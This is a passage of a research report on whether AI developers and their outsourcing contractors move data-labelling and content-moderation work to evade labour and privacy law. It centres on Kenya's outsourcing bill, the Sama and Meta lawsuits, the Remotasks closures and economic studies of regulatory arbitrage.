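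Kenya's parliament has been considering a bill, reproduced in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), that could reduce the risk to lead firms. Clause 10 would extend the definition of "employee" to people who work remotely or on site in an outsourcing arrangement. Clause 11 would make the BPO responsible for any claim under the employment contract and bar it from arguing that someone else benefited from the work.

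The government presents the bill as an extension of rights. The majority leader in the National Assembly, Kimani Ichung'wah, says in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that the current Employment Act assumes a physical workplace. But tech workers who petitioned against the bill argue in Wanjiku's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* (2025) that it places liability solely on the BPO, even where the lead firm provides the tools and manages the work.

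The bill contains no express exemption for lead firms, so a moderator could still argue that Meta was also an employer. But the petitioners have a point, because a judge who already has a defendant responsible for "any claim" has less reason to look for another. GIZ wrongly describes the bill as a law that has already undone the moderators' victory. In July 2026 it was still at second reading in the National Assembly, according to *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026), and a court had dismissed the petition as premature.

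### What an hour of labelling costs

The law's effect on location depends on how its costs compare with wages. For work of equal quality, the cost of an hour can be written as

C = w + m + p × D

Here w is the hourly wage, and m is what the law requires an employer to spend on top of it, such as payroll taxes, paid leave and safety measures. p is the chance that somebody enforces a duty the firm has breached, and D is the resulting damages and legal fees, spread over the hours worked. The figures below are invented to show how these terms combine.

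| | Wage | Mandated costs | Chance of enforcement × damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | $18.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $25.00 |
| Poor country | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $2.60 |
| Poor country with active courts | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $3.50 |
| Poor country with inactive courts | $2.20 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $2.70 |

Moving the work from the rich country to the first poor country saves $22.40 an hour. Lower wages account for $16 of that (71%), and weaker labour law accounts for the other $6.40 (29%).

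The choice between the last two countries, however, depends on law alone. A firm that looked only at pay would choose the country with active courts, where wages are 20 cents lower. But legal costs there are a dollar higher, so the work goes to the country with inactive courts, even though the sum involved is under 4% of what the firm saved by leaving the rich country.

Part of the $16 wage gap is due to labour law, since minimum wages and union rights raise pay in the rich country. If the wage there would fall from $18 to $15 without them, labour law accounts for $3 of the gap, and the share due to wages drops from 71% to 58%. Pay in the poor countries may need almost no adjustment, since annotators there often earn more than the legal minimum.

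The last term is the least certain. The moderators' claim against Meta comes to about $8.6 million each, or more than $2,100 an hour if each worked 4,000 hours (roughly two years). If a lead firm saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying that in full, its expected cost would be about $2.16 an hour, more than the wage. Courts seldom award anything near that much. With damages of $10,000 each and a one-in-ten chance of paying, the expected cost falls to 25 cents an hour. Until a country has had its first big case, nobody can tell which figure is closer, so the same labour statute may cost a firm almost nothing or more than its whole payroll.

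Using a contractor can reduce a lead firm's expected liability. Suppose that the $1.00 in the country with active courts reflects a 5% chance of paying $20 per hour worked. If the only defendant is a BPO whose assets would cover just $4 of that, the expected payment falls to 20 cents and the total cost to $2.70, the same as in the country with inactive courts. The lead firm can therefore save as much by outsourcing as it might by moving, so it has less reason to leave a country as long as only the contractor is liable.

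Lower label quality can outweigh a small saving from weaker labour law. If 95% of labels are usable in the country with active courts but only 70% are in the other, an hour's worth of good labels costs $3.68 in the first country and $3.86 in the second. Moving also costs money. For a site with 200 annotators each working 2,000 hours a year, the 80-cent hourly difference is worth $320,000 a year, so a $1 million move would take more than three years to pay off. However, preference labelling contracts often last only a few weeks, and switching countries for a new contract costs much less than closing an office.

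The price a lead firm pays can be far above the contractor's costs. Former Sama employees said they had earned $2 an hour while the contract rate was $12, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. If that is right, and Sama had passed on the whole increase, doubling their pay would have raised the price by only a sixth. Large differences in labour standards between poor countries may therefore have only a small effect on a developer's bill.

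### Evidence from factories

Economists have tested for regulatory arbitrage in industries with better records than AI data work. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Levinson and Taylor studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Because pollution-control costs and imports can affect each other, they isolated the part of each industry's cost increase that came from conditions in the states where it operated. Net imports rose most in the industries where pollution-control costs had risen most. In the 20 industries most affected by regulation, it accounted for more than half of the growth in trade.

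Rema Hanna followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010). Only some of their plants were in counties where the Clean Air Act imposed strict limits, so Hanna could compare regulated firms with others. The regulated firms increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, without favouring developing countries. Stricter rules at home pushed production abroad, but Hanna found no sign that weak rules abroad determined where it went.

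Battery recycling is a clearer case of dirty work moving to a poorer country. After the United States tightened its standard for airborne lead in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), also found that babies' health at birth deteriorated within two miles of Mexican recycling plants, compared with areas slightly farther away. Controlling lead is a large part of the cost of recycling a battery. Data labelling is even easier to move, but legal compliance is a much smaller part of its cost, at least when the alternative is doing the work in a rich country.

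Research on labour standards is more divided. William Olney's *A Race to the Bottom?* (2013) found that American multinationals invested more in rich countries where governments had relaxed employment protection. The effect was larger for more mobile kinds of investment. This is relevant to data work, which is highly mobile because it requires little more than computers and an internet connection.

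Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, in *Can Labor Regulation Hinder Economic Performance?* (2004), compared Indian states that amended the same national labour law in different directions between 1958 and 1992. They estimated that West Bengal's registered manufacturing output in 1990 would have been 24% higher without its pro-worker amendments. Other economists have disputed how Besley and Burgess classified the amendments. Their design still suits the question of data work, because companies choosing between Indian states face the same currency, trade policy and constitution.

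Layna Mosley and Saika Uno reached a less pessimistic result in *Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?* (2007). Across 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002, more foreign direct investment was associated with better labour rights, while more trade was generally associated with worse ones. In both cases, any causation could run in either direction. If the results reflect a difference between owning a factory and buying from a subcontractor, the trade result is the relevant one for data work, because lead firms buy most of it from other companies.

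Higher labour standards do not always drive jobs away. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse's *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010) studied Indonesian factories that activists targeted in the 1990s. Real wages rose considerably more there than at comparable plants. Profits fell and some small plants closed, but the paper found no significant loss of employment.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of data work. It would need dated records of orders from a country that changed its labour law, covering the periods before and after the change, and from similar countries where the law stayed the same. Lead firms and their vendors keep these records private.

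### Where online freelancers find work

The closest evidence comes from two studies of online freelancing, which group data entry with programming, design and writing. Both support the view that wages, language and skills explain most of where the work goes.

In *The global polarisation of remote work*, Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.8 million jobs on one large platform between 2013 and 2020, with workers in 139 countries. They related the number of jobs in each country to its population, schooling, income, internet access, price level, official language and specialisation in IT. These factors accounted for almost three quarters of the variation in job numbers between countries.

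Braesemann and colleagues estimate that, other things equal, countries with English as an official language attracted about twice as many jobs as other countries (a coefficient of 0.68 on a roughly logarithmic scale). A rise of ten percentage points in the share of people with secondary education was associated with about 80% more jobs. Countries where freelancers charged less also attracted more work, but the study concludes that price differences explain only a minor share of the global pattern. Workers in five countries (India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh) completed more than half the jobs. American freelancers charged over $30 an hour on average, about five times as much as those in Bangladesh or the Philippines, and still found plenty of clients.

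These results suggest that low labour costs alone do not attract the work. The poorest countries have the lowest wages and some of the weakest enforcement of labour law, yet they get hardly any of it. In 2020 only 15% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least ten jobs per million people. A country seems to need decent internet access and schooling before low wages or weak labour law can attract this work.

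Labour law is not among the variables, however. Since cheap countries also tend to enforce it weakly, some of the apparent effect of low prices could be an effect of weak law. A more basic problem is that freelancers have few labour rights anywhere. A client can avoid most German employment law by hiring a freelancer in Germany, so freelancing is poor evidence of how employment law affects where work goes.

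van Slageren, Herrmann and Frenken (2022), in *Is the online gig economy beyond national reach?*, come closer to a test of the law. They collected 28,539 hirings of skilled freelancers between 26 European countries over five years, and used a gravity model, which economists borrowed from physics. It predicts more hiring between two countries when both have large online markets, and less when they are far apart. The researchers then checked whether other differences between the countries changed the flow.

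In a study of freelance hiring in Europe, clients hired more freelancers from countries with lower wages, from nearby countries and from countries that shared their language. Differences in formal institutions hardly mattered. The study mainly measured these differences by combining scores for the rule of law, corruption and the quality of government into one distance between each pair of countries. That distance is the same whether a strict country hires from a lax one or the reverse, so it can show that clients avoid unfamiliar systems but not that they seek out lax ones. The study also controlled for the gap in employment protection, which does distinguish stricter countries from laxer ones, but that protection covers employees rather than freelancers. No European country enforces labour law as weakly as some of the countries that sell annotation, so the study offers little evidence on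 how lead firms choose between Kenya, Ghana and Venezuela.

Offshoring for cheap labour also predates the disputes about AI. Braesemann and colleagues note that American Airlines opened an office in Barbados in 1983, flew its paperwork there, and received the digitised results by satellite, at half the labour cost. Data work followed established outsourcing routes. According to Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South*, the Philippines was already an outsourcing destination because of its young, English-speaking population. India supplies about a third of the world's online freelancers.

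### Contracts that keep workers at a distance

GIZ makes the strongest opposing case, describing the chain of intermediaries as "engineered to allow evasion of accountability". It draws on the work of the scholars Surya Deva and Harpreet Kaur Anand, who argue that parent companies spread responsibility across borders to insulate themselves from what subcontractors do. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* makes a similar point about platforms, which let companies buy labour on demand without formally employing the workers.

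The structure has that effect, but it is harder to prove that companies chose it for that reason. The best evidence comes from the politics of the Kenyan bill, which parliament published in November 2024, two months after Meta lost its appeal. Its sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, wrote on X that businesses had requested the changes "to make us more attractive for investment", according to Kenyans.co.ke. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports the petitioners' allegation that Meta and Sama lobbied for protection from future lawsuits, and that technology companies threatened to withdraw investments. President William Ruto had also intervened publicly, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*.

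The lobbying remains an allegation, but the sponsor's own account shows that outsourcing companies wanted the law changed. They would have little reason to ask for a new liability rule if liability did not affect their plans. This suggests that liability affects how they structure their contracts and whether they stay in Kenya, but it does not show that weak labour law brought them there.

The two explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest. A lead firm can move work abroad because an hour of labour costs a tenth as much there, and then use a contractor to avoid lawsuits. The explanations lead to different predictions only about how firms choose between poor countries with similar wages and skills.

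### Why Kenya became a hub

Kenya is evidence against the idea that weak law on paper attracts data work. It has had a privacy statute modelled on the GDPR since 2019, a constitution that protects union rights, and judges willing to rule against Meta. It also has far more online work than most African countries. Braesemann and colleagues found that Kenya's participation per head was comparable to that of the United States. CIPIT puts the country's digital gig workforce at about 638,400 in 2019 and more than 2.4 million in 2023, although the two figures come from different surveys.

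The privacy act is weak evidence either way, because it barely changes the cost of data work and a country can have strong privacy protection and still protect workers poorly. A Nairobi office that labels American text has much the same wage bill with the act as without it. Participants in GIZ's African consultation called the act a regional benchmark but noted that it does little to govern data crossing borders or the early stages of AI production.

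Kenya's education, internet connections and established outsourcing companies, together with youth unemployment that CIPIT puts at about 26%, explain its position better than low wages or weak labour law alone. In neighbouring Uganda, English is also an official language, wages are lower, and the statutory minimum has been 6,000 shillings a month (less than $2) since 1984. If lead firms looked only for cheap labour or weak labour law, Uganda should be the larger hub. Tax may also have helped Kenya. Sama's local subsidiary is called Samasource Kenya EPZ, short for export processing zone, and Kenya offers companies in these zones a ten-year holiday from corporate tax. A firm that came for the tax holiday would be engaging in regulatory arbitrage, but of a kind unrelated to labour rights.

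The timing, however, weakens the case against the legal explanation. Sama was working in Nairobi years before the 2023 ruling on Meta. When lead firms first bought labels there, no Kenyan court had held a foreign client responsible for a contractor's staff, so the expected cost of enforcement would have looked close to zero. Kenya had good labour law on paper but almost no record of applying it to companies like them. If weak enforcement was part of the attraction, orders should move after 2023 to places with similar wages where courts are less likely to hold foreign clients responsible. Some lead firms did leave Kenya after workers sued or organised.

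## What did companies do when workers won in court or lawmakers stepped in?

Kenya comes close to being a natural experiment. From 2022, lawsuits steadily raised the chance that a foreign lead firm would be held legally responsible for a contractor's staff there, while wages, schooling and internet access in Nairobi changed much more slowly. If lead firms were avoiding that risk, we would expect them to have left soon after the rulings and moved the kind of work the rulings covered.

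Most of the lawsuits concern content moderation, which is a separate business from AI annotation. The same contractor may sell both, but the two kinds of work left Kenya at different times.

| Date | What happened | Kind of work | Earlier legal events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Sama dropped OpenAI's contracts | Annotation | No suit yet |
| January to March 2023 | Sama stopped reviewing posts for Meta | Moderation | First suit, May 2022 |
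| By late 2023 | Another contractor was moderating for Meta in Ghana | Moderation | Kenyan court treated Meta as an employer, June 2023 |
| March 2024 | Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan | Annotation | No known suit against Scale there |
| April 2026 | Meta ended a major contract with Sama | Annotation | Meta lost its appeal, September 2024; privacy inquiry, March 2026 |
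| November 2026 | News broke of Sama's liquidation | Mainly annotation | Suits still pending |

### Sama before the lawsuits

Sama, an annotation company based in San Francisco, began as a non-profit called Samasource that hired young people from poor neighbourhoods. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes how development agencies backed it. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its Kenyan work between 2009 and 2015, and the company said at a 2017 meeting that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. These subsidies, which had nothing to do with labour law, are another reason for Kenya's early lead in data work.

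Meta, then called Facebook, hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and Sama's workers in Nairobi later moderated posts for it. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, led an attempt to form a union there. Sama's dismissal letter accused Motaung of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk, although Sama says it fired Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues.

According to *Time*'s 2023 investigation, OpenAI signed contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000, to label passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. Vota notes that roughly three dozen people did this work. Most moved to lower-paid projects, and the others lost their jobs.

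Sama probably left because it had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal to possess in the United States. Sama blamed instructions that OpenAI had added after the work began, and OpenAI called it a miscommunication. In the same month, *Time* had also exposed the conditions of Sama's Facebook moderators, so Sama had reason to fear a second scandal. A court ruling cannot explain the exit, because no moderator or annotator had yet sued.

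### Meta's argument that it was not in Kenya

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to BHRRC, a business and human rights group, the claim alleged that Sama had used misleading job advertisements to recruit moderators, and that bringing people from other African countries on false pretences amounted to human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

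Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because its companies were incorporated in the United States and Ireland. According to Toussaint Nothias of New York University, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused in February 2023 to remove Meta from the case, partly because it offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. Meta challenged the decision, and Gakeri did not allow Motaung's lawyers to serve papers on Meta abroad until January 2024.

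A second case had begun in March 2023, when 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal after Sama began winding down its moderation work. They also alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, the Luxembourg company Majorel, not to hire them. In June the employment court treated Meta as the moderators' true employer, partly because they had reviewed posts using Facebook's own software. It ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychiatric and psychological care.

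In August 2023, Meta agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, with 21 days to reach a settlement. The talks failed, and Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, accused the other side of asking for extensions to buy time. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue.

A third suit accuses Meta of amplifying hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war. Meta again objected to the Kenyan courts' jurisdiction. According to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case*, Kenyan courts had already dismissed this objection three times when the High Court dismissed it again in April 2025. Meta kept losing, but the dispute over jurisdiction took more than two years in Motaung's case alone. In April 2026 the moderators still had no final judgment.

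The amount of money at stake is also unclear. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the moderators want $1.6 billion, the figure behind the previous section's estimate of $8.6 million each. But Nothias and TechCabal both say the petitioners in the Ethiopian case requested the $1.6 billion, as a fund for victims of hateful content. If they are right, Meta stood to lose far less in the moderators' suit than most coverage suggests.

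Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that the 30 moderators in a newer case are demanding 3.6 billion shillings. At about 129 shillings to the dollar, that is roughly $930,000 each, which is about a ninth of the earlier estimate but still more than 250 times the annual pay of a typical Sama worker.

### What leaving Kenya could achieve

A lead firm that leaves a country doesn't escape claims about work its contractor has already done there. Leaving can at most help it avoid new claims, and how well that works depends on why the courts accepted jurisdiction.

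In the Ethiopian case, the High Court relied on Facebook having a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the petition (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). On the court's reasoning, closing the centre would not have ended the existing case, but it could have made a later one harder to bring.

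Gakeri's reasoning gives a company less to gain by moving jobs out of Kenya. Meta, for example, sells advertising there whether its moderators work in Nairobi or Accra. But a moderator in Ghana would have trouble using the ruling, because Kenyan employment law would not normally cover a job performed in Ghana under a Ghanaian contract. Moving the jobs therefore still reduces Meta's risk of employment claims in Kenya.

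### Moderation moves to Ghana

Accounts differ on who ended the moderation work. Nothias writes that Meta decided to close the Nairobi hub in January 2023. Vota writes that Sama itself chose to leave moderation, with the loss of about 200 jobs. If Sama made the decision, the closure was a contractor dropping a small and troublesome line of business rather than Meta fleeing Kenya's courts. Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told the BBC in August 2023 that, with hindsight, the company would not have taken the contract.

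Sama announced its exit eight months after Motaung sued, before any judge had ruled against Meta. The lawsuit and the publicity around it may have contributed to that decision, but the later rulings could not have.

Meta seems to have responded first by changing contractors within Kenya. Majorel already had a Nairobi office, and the 183 moderators complained that it had rejected them for much the same jobs. In March 2023 an interim court order stopped Meta from handing the work to Majorel while the case continued. Some of the work then appeared in Ghana. In April 2025 the *Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that about 150 people were moderating for Meta in Accra, employed by Majorel, by then owned by the French outsourcing group Teleperformance. One of them had moved there from Ethiopia in late 2023.

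The move from Nairobi to Accra is the best evidence for regulatory arbitrage in this sequence. The courts had made content moderation riskier in Nairobi, and an order had blocked the easiest way of keeping it there. Language does not explain the choice of Accra, since English is an official language in both Kenya and Ghana, and the contractors in both cities brought in moderators from elsewhere in Africa.

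The main alternative explanation for the move to Ghana is lower wages. The same reports put basic pay in Accra at about 1,300 cedis a month (£64), with bonuses that could bring the total to about £243. Nation reports that Sama's moderators in Nairobi had earned as little as $1.50 an hour, or around $260 for a full month. On basic pay alone, a cost-cutting company might have chosen Ghana without any lawsuit. But a worker in Accra who earned the full bonus made over $300 a month, more than the Nairobi figure, so the move may not have saved money. Meta had also kept its moderators in Nairobi for about four years at Kenyan wages.

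By April 2025, Foxglove was already preparing claims in Ghana with a local law firm. Teleperformance denied mistreating its staff. If Ghanaian judges rule as the Kenyan ones did, the move to Ghana will have gained Meta a few years. That may be enough, since Meta can switch contractors at the end of each agreement.

### The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill

Kenya's government responded to the rulings by trying to keep the outsourcing companies. At a public meeting in December 2024, President William Ruto said that Sama had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble". Nation also quotes him as telling the companies that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". Ruto had a political interest in blaming the lawsuits for lost jobs, and Sama stayed in Nairobi. But even a threat to leave can be a form of regulatory arbitrage if it persuades a government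 to change the rules.

The proposed change is in Senate Bill No. 51 of 2024, whose text the library of Kenya's parliament holds. Besides the clause that makes a BPO answerable for its workers' claims and bars the defence that someone else benefited, two provisions affect annotators and moderators:

- An employer is a person who "has entered into a contract of service" with a worker. The definition includes that person's agents and managers but does not mention clients.
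- A BPO must make sure that its staff have the tools they need, even if a "third beneficiary" of their work owns those tools.

The first provision changes little, because Kenya's Employment Act already defines an employer by the contract of service, and the court still treated Meta as one. The second could matter more, because the judge had relied on the moderators' use of Facebook's software, and the bill treats client-owned tools as a normal part of outsourcing that leaves the BPO in charge. Meta's lawyers could cite it to argue that courts shouldn't infer employment from the use of a client's software. A parallel change to the Occupational Safety and Health Act uses the same definition of an employer, so psychological injuries would raise the same question of who the employer is.

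TechCabal presented the liability clause as a way to stop BPOs evading responsibility, and quoted a commercial lawyer who feared it would deter outsourcing companies. Mutemi, by contrast, told The EastAfrican, in an interview quoted by Nation, that the bill "grants immunity to tech companies". TechCabal is right about the contractor, which loses a defence under the clause. Mutemi overstates the effect on the client, since workers could still sue Meta, although the bill does not specify the client's own duties.

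The clause also does little for a worker whose BPO has lost its only large client and cannot pay. A bill meant to protect workers would have made the lead firm jointly liable, as Philippine law does for unpaid wages.

The outsourcing clauses were not in force in late November 2026. Mzalendo records that the Senate passed the bill on 7 August 2025 and lists no presidential assent. The bill was still at second reading in the National Assembly in July 2026.

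Much of the confusion comes from a second bill with the same name. National Assembly Bill No. 49, which Mzalendo tracks separately, became law on 11 December 2024, the same month as Ruto's remarks. EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) lists banking, microfinance, standards and special economic zones among the subjects of that act, but not employment. When Ruto announced that the law had changed, the Senate had not yet given the outsourcing bill its first reading. Even the Nation article says in one place that the Senate passed the bill "into law" and in another that it still had to go to the National Assembly.

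The bill never took effect, so it cannot have caused any of the departures. The prospect of it did not keep Meta's annotation contract in Nairobi either.

### Meta ends its annotation contract

Sama kept labelling data for Meta for three years after it stopped moderating content. On 16 April 2026 it gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta had ended a major contract and that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. The Associated Press distinguishes this work from the earlier moderation, and TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes the contract as "content and data annotation".

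Meta probably did not end its annotation contract in Nairobi to evade accountability, although *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta’s evasion*, by the labour rights group Equidem, accuses it of doing so. Equidem is right that Meta faced sustained scrutiny from Kenya's courts, but the Court of Appeal had ruled 19 months earlier, and the employment court had treated Meta as an employer almost three years earlier. If Meta had feared those rulings enough to leave, it would probably have left sooner. The pending suits are also about moderation that stopped in 2023, so ending the annotation contract did not remove them.

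In late 2024, after the appeal, TechCabal reported that Sama was labelling data for Microsoft, Google and Walmart. Those companies could face the same Kenyan courts through the same contractor, but nobody had sued them. That they stayed is partial evidence that the change in the law was not enough to drive annotation out of Kenya, though the change may have worried Meta more.

A scandal fits the timing better than the labour rulings, which came years earlier. HapaKenya (2026) links the end of the contract to reports that Sama's annotators had to label intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it was investigating, and Sama issued the redundancy notices 16 days later. However, HapaKenya offers the connection as speculation, and a contract of this size could have been under review for months.

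The scandal does not rule out regulatory arbitrage, because the investigation was also a legal risk, but the relevant law would be privacy law. If Meta then sent the labelling to a country with a weaker privacy regulator, avoiding the law would be a plausible motive. If Meta sent it to a contractor in the United States or stopped collecting the labels, the motive was more likely embarrassment. Neither company has disclosed what happened to the work.

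Meta's demand had changed as well. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of Sama's largest competitors, which gave it a financial reason to send annotation work there. Models were also taking over simple labelling. Cheaper labour is a less convincing explanation, since there is no report that Sama's prices had risen. It would become more convincing if the work were found to have moved to a lower-wage country.

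Ending the contract cost Meta little. Kenya's Employment Act requires notice and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year, but Sama, as the employer, had to pay it. According to a randomised study of Sama's training programme, which Vota summarises, delivery-centre workers earned about $301 a month and had an average tenure of 25 months in 2020. At that pay and tenure, minimum severance would be about $300 each, or roughly $330,000 for all 1,108 workers.

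The same study shows why the loss was serious for the workers. Economists randomly assigned 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training to one of three groups. Those who received training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group. Those who received only the training earned no more than the comparison group after two and a half years. Former Sama workers in the study kept higher earnings, but they had left one at a time, and the most employable may have been the most likely to leave. In 2026, more than a thousand people with similar skills started looking for work at the same time.

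### Sama's liquidation

Seven months after the redundancies, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. The report was based on a letter to creditors that *Time* had seen.

The lawsuits may well have helped bring Sama down. It had been paying lawyers since 2022, and large unresolved claims make a contractor a risky partner for new clients and lenders. But a failing company also has an incentive to blame its opponents, and Sama had just lost Meta, the client behind a large part of its Nairobi operation. Two weeks before the liquidation became public, Vota argued that Sama's backers had never accounted for this dependence. Comparing Sama's legal bills with the revenue it lost in April would help separate the two causes. If Sama was profitable until the contract ended, litigation was not the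 main reason it failed.

Whatever the cause, the contractor has gone, leaving only the lead firm. In a liquidation, workers who win damages usually have to share what is left with other creditors. The moderators' claim against Meta is therefore worth more to them than when they filed it, and the bill's plan to rely on BPOs looks weaker. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, responded by asking for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the organisation's complaint that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor.

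### Remotasks leaves countries where nobody had sued

Scale AI recruited annotators in poorer countries through Remotasks, a microtask platform. In March 2024 it closed the platform to workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. The news site Rest of World reported that workers learned of the closure by email or when they were locked out, and that Scale gave no clear reason.

The employment court's ruling in the case against Meta may have prompted the Kenyan closure nine months later, but it had no force in Nigeria or Pakistan. Even in Kenya, the ruling concerned office staff employed by a contractor, while Remotasks workers would first have had to prove that they were employees. A single explanation for all three closures would have to apply in all three countries, and they did not all have an active employment court.

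Fraud and poor-quality work are more promising explanations for the closures. Annotation platforms have long struggled with people who share accounts or automate their answers, and the platform that capped Venezuelans at 10% of its tasks gave poor work as one reason. Scale's customers also wanted different labour by 2024. Its Remotasks platform had grown by selling simple image labelling, much of it for self-driving cars, while developers of language models were asking for graduates who could write and judge answers. Scale recruited those graduates through another platform, Outlier, largely in richer countries. A search for lower wages cannot explain the closures, because Scale was giving up some of its cheapest workers.

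The closures show how easily a platform can leave. Sama had to issue formal notices to its employees and owed them severance. Remotasks held that it owed its workers neither, because it had never employed them. Labour law had imposed almost no costs on Scale in Kenya, so Scale had little to escape, and the same weak protection let it leave overnight.

### Sued in California

Between December 2024 and January 2025, American workers filed three lawsuits against Scale in San Francisco, where it has its headquarters. In two, workers accused Scale of underpaying them and misclassifying them as independent contractors. In the third, workers said that writing and reading disturbing material for AI projects had harmed them psychologically, a claim similar to the one made by the moderators in Nairobi. In May 2025, a worker brought a proposed class action against Surge AI, also over contractor status.

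Scale denied wrongdoing and promised to defend itself. The US Department of Labor closed its inquiry into Scale's pay practices in May 2025. California is among the strictest American states on employment status, since it presumes that a worker is an employee, and a platform can exclude the residents of one state about as easily as it can exclude Kenyans. Yet neither Scale nor Surge announced that it would leave California, and both continued to recruit Americans, Scale through Outlier and Surge through a site called DataAnnotation.

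This is partly because leaving would have achieved less. Scale and Surge are Californian companies, so they could not have argued, as Meta did in Kenya, that the local courts had no power over them. American law also lets companies require workers to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which can keep the expected cost of a claim low even where the statute is strict.

Demand also mattered, because clients were paying for fluent American English and American professional qualifications, which Scale could not buy in a country with weaker labour law. In 2025 it publicised how many American jobs its industry supported. Workers who are hard to replace can sue without losing the work, whereas a moderator in Nairobi competes with moderators in Accra. If this is right, the threat of regulatory arbitrage is greatest for simple tasks and smallest for expert preference labels.

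Scale's later cuts show why the order of events is weak evidence of cause. In July 2025, about six months after the suits, it laid off 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors. Hardly anyone blamed the lawsuits, because other events explained the cuts better. Meta had just bought its stake, rival developers were taking their business elsewhere, and Scale's new chief executive said that it had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. Meta's departure from Sama looks more like an attempt to avoid the courts partly because less is known about the reasons for it.

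### Comparing sued and unsued contractors

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what happened to similar contractors that nobody had sued. The usual method is a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. The figures here are invented and show the hours of annotation that foreign clients ordered, with the level before the Kenyan rulings set at 100.

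| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sued contractor in Nairobi | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| Unsued contractors in Nairobi | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Similar contractors in other countries | 100 | 90 | −10 |

In this example, orders fell by 10 even where no court had intervened, which would reflect automation or weaker demand. Nairobi contractors that had not been sued lost a further 20, which is the best estimate of the effect of Kenya's new legal risk if nothing else changed only in Kenya, such as taxes or the exchange rate. The sued contractor lost another 40 because of its own lawsuit, bad publicity or the loss of one client.

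If clients were avoiding Kenyan labour law, the contractors that were not sued should also have lost many orders, since the rulings exposed their clients too. If those contractors' orders held steady while Sama's collapsed, clients were avoiding Sama rather than Kenya. Separating the effect of a lawsuit from that of a scandal would also require data on contractors that had damaging press coverage but no lawsuit.

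Foreign contractors would give a cleaner estimate of the effects of automation and demand if they were in a country that was unlikely to receive Nairobi's lost orders. If those orders went to Accra, a comparison between the two cities would count the same hours twice, once as Kenya's loss and once as Ghana's gain. A separate count of orders in Accra would then show how much work had moved there.

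Moderation and annotation would also need separate counts. On the evidence so far, moderation left Nairobi within about a year of the main ruling and reappeared in a country where workers had similar skills. Meta's annotation work stayed until a scandal and a change of suppliers gave the company other reasons to move it. CloudFactory, another annotation company with a history in Nairobi, would be an obvious comparison, but its order book is private. Sama's may become public, because whoever winds up the company will have to account to creditors for its contracts and debts.

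## Do developers collect more personal data where privacy law is weaker?

Developers can collect people's posts, photographs and voices without hiring anyone, so wages affect where they get personal data less than where they hire annotators. Any effect of privacy law should therefore be easier to see. The best evidence comes from companies that treated users of the same product differently in different countries. There, stronger privacy law delayed training and gave people a way to refuse, but it seldom kept their data out of training permanently.

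### Privacy law in five places

Most privacy laws require a legal basis for using someone's personal data, meaning a reason the law accepts. One such basis is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use the data without consent if its interest outweighs those of the people the data is about.

| | Legal basis for training | Right to object | Biometric data | Transfers abroad | Highest fine |
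|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | One of six, usually legitimate interest | Yes, but a company with compelling grounds may continue | Needs explicit consent or another exception if used to identify people | To approved countries, or with safeguards such as standard contracts | €20 million or 4% of world turnover, whichever is higher |
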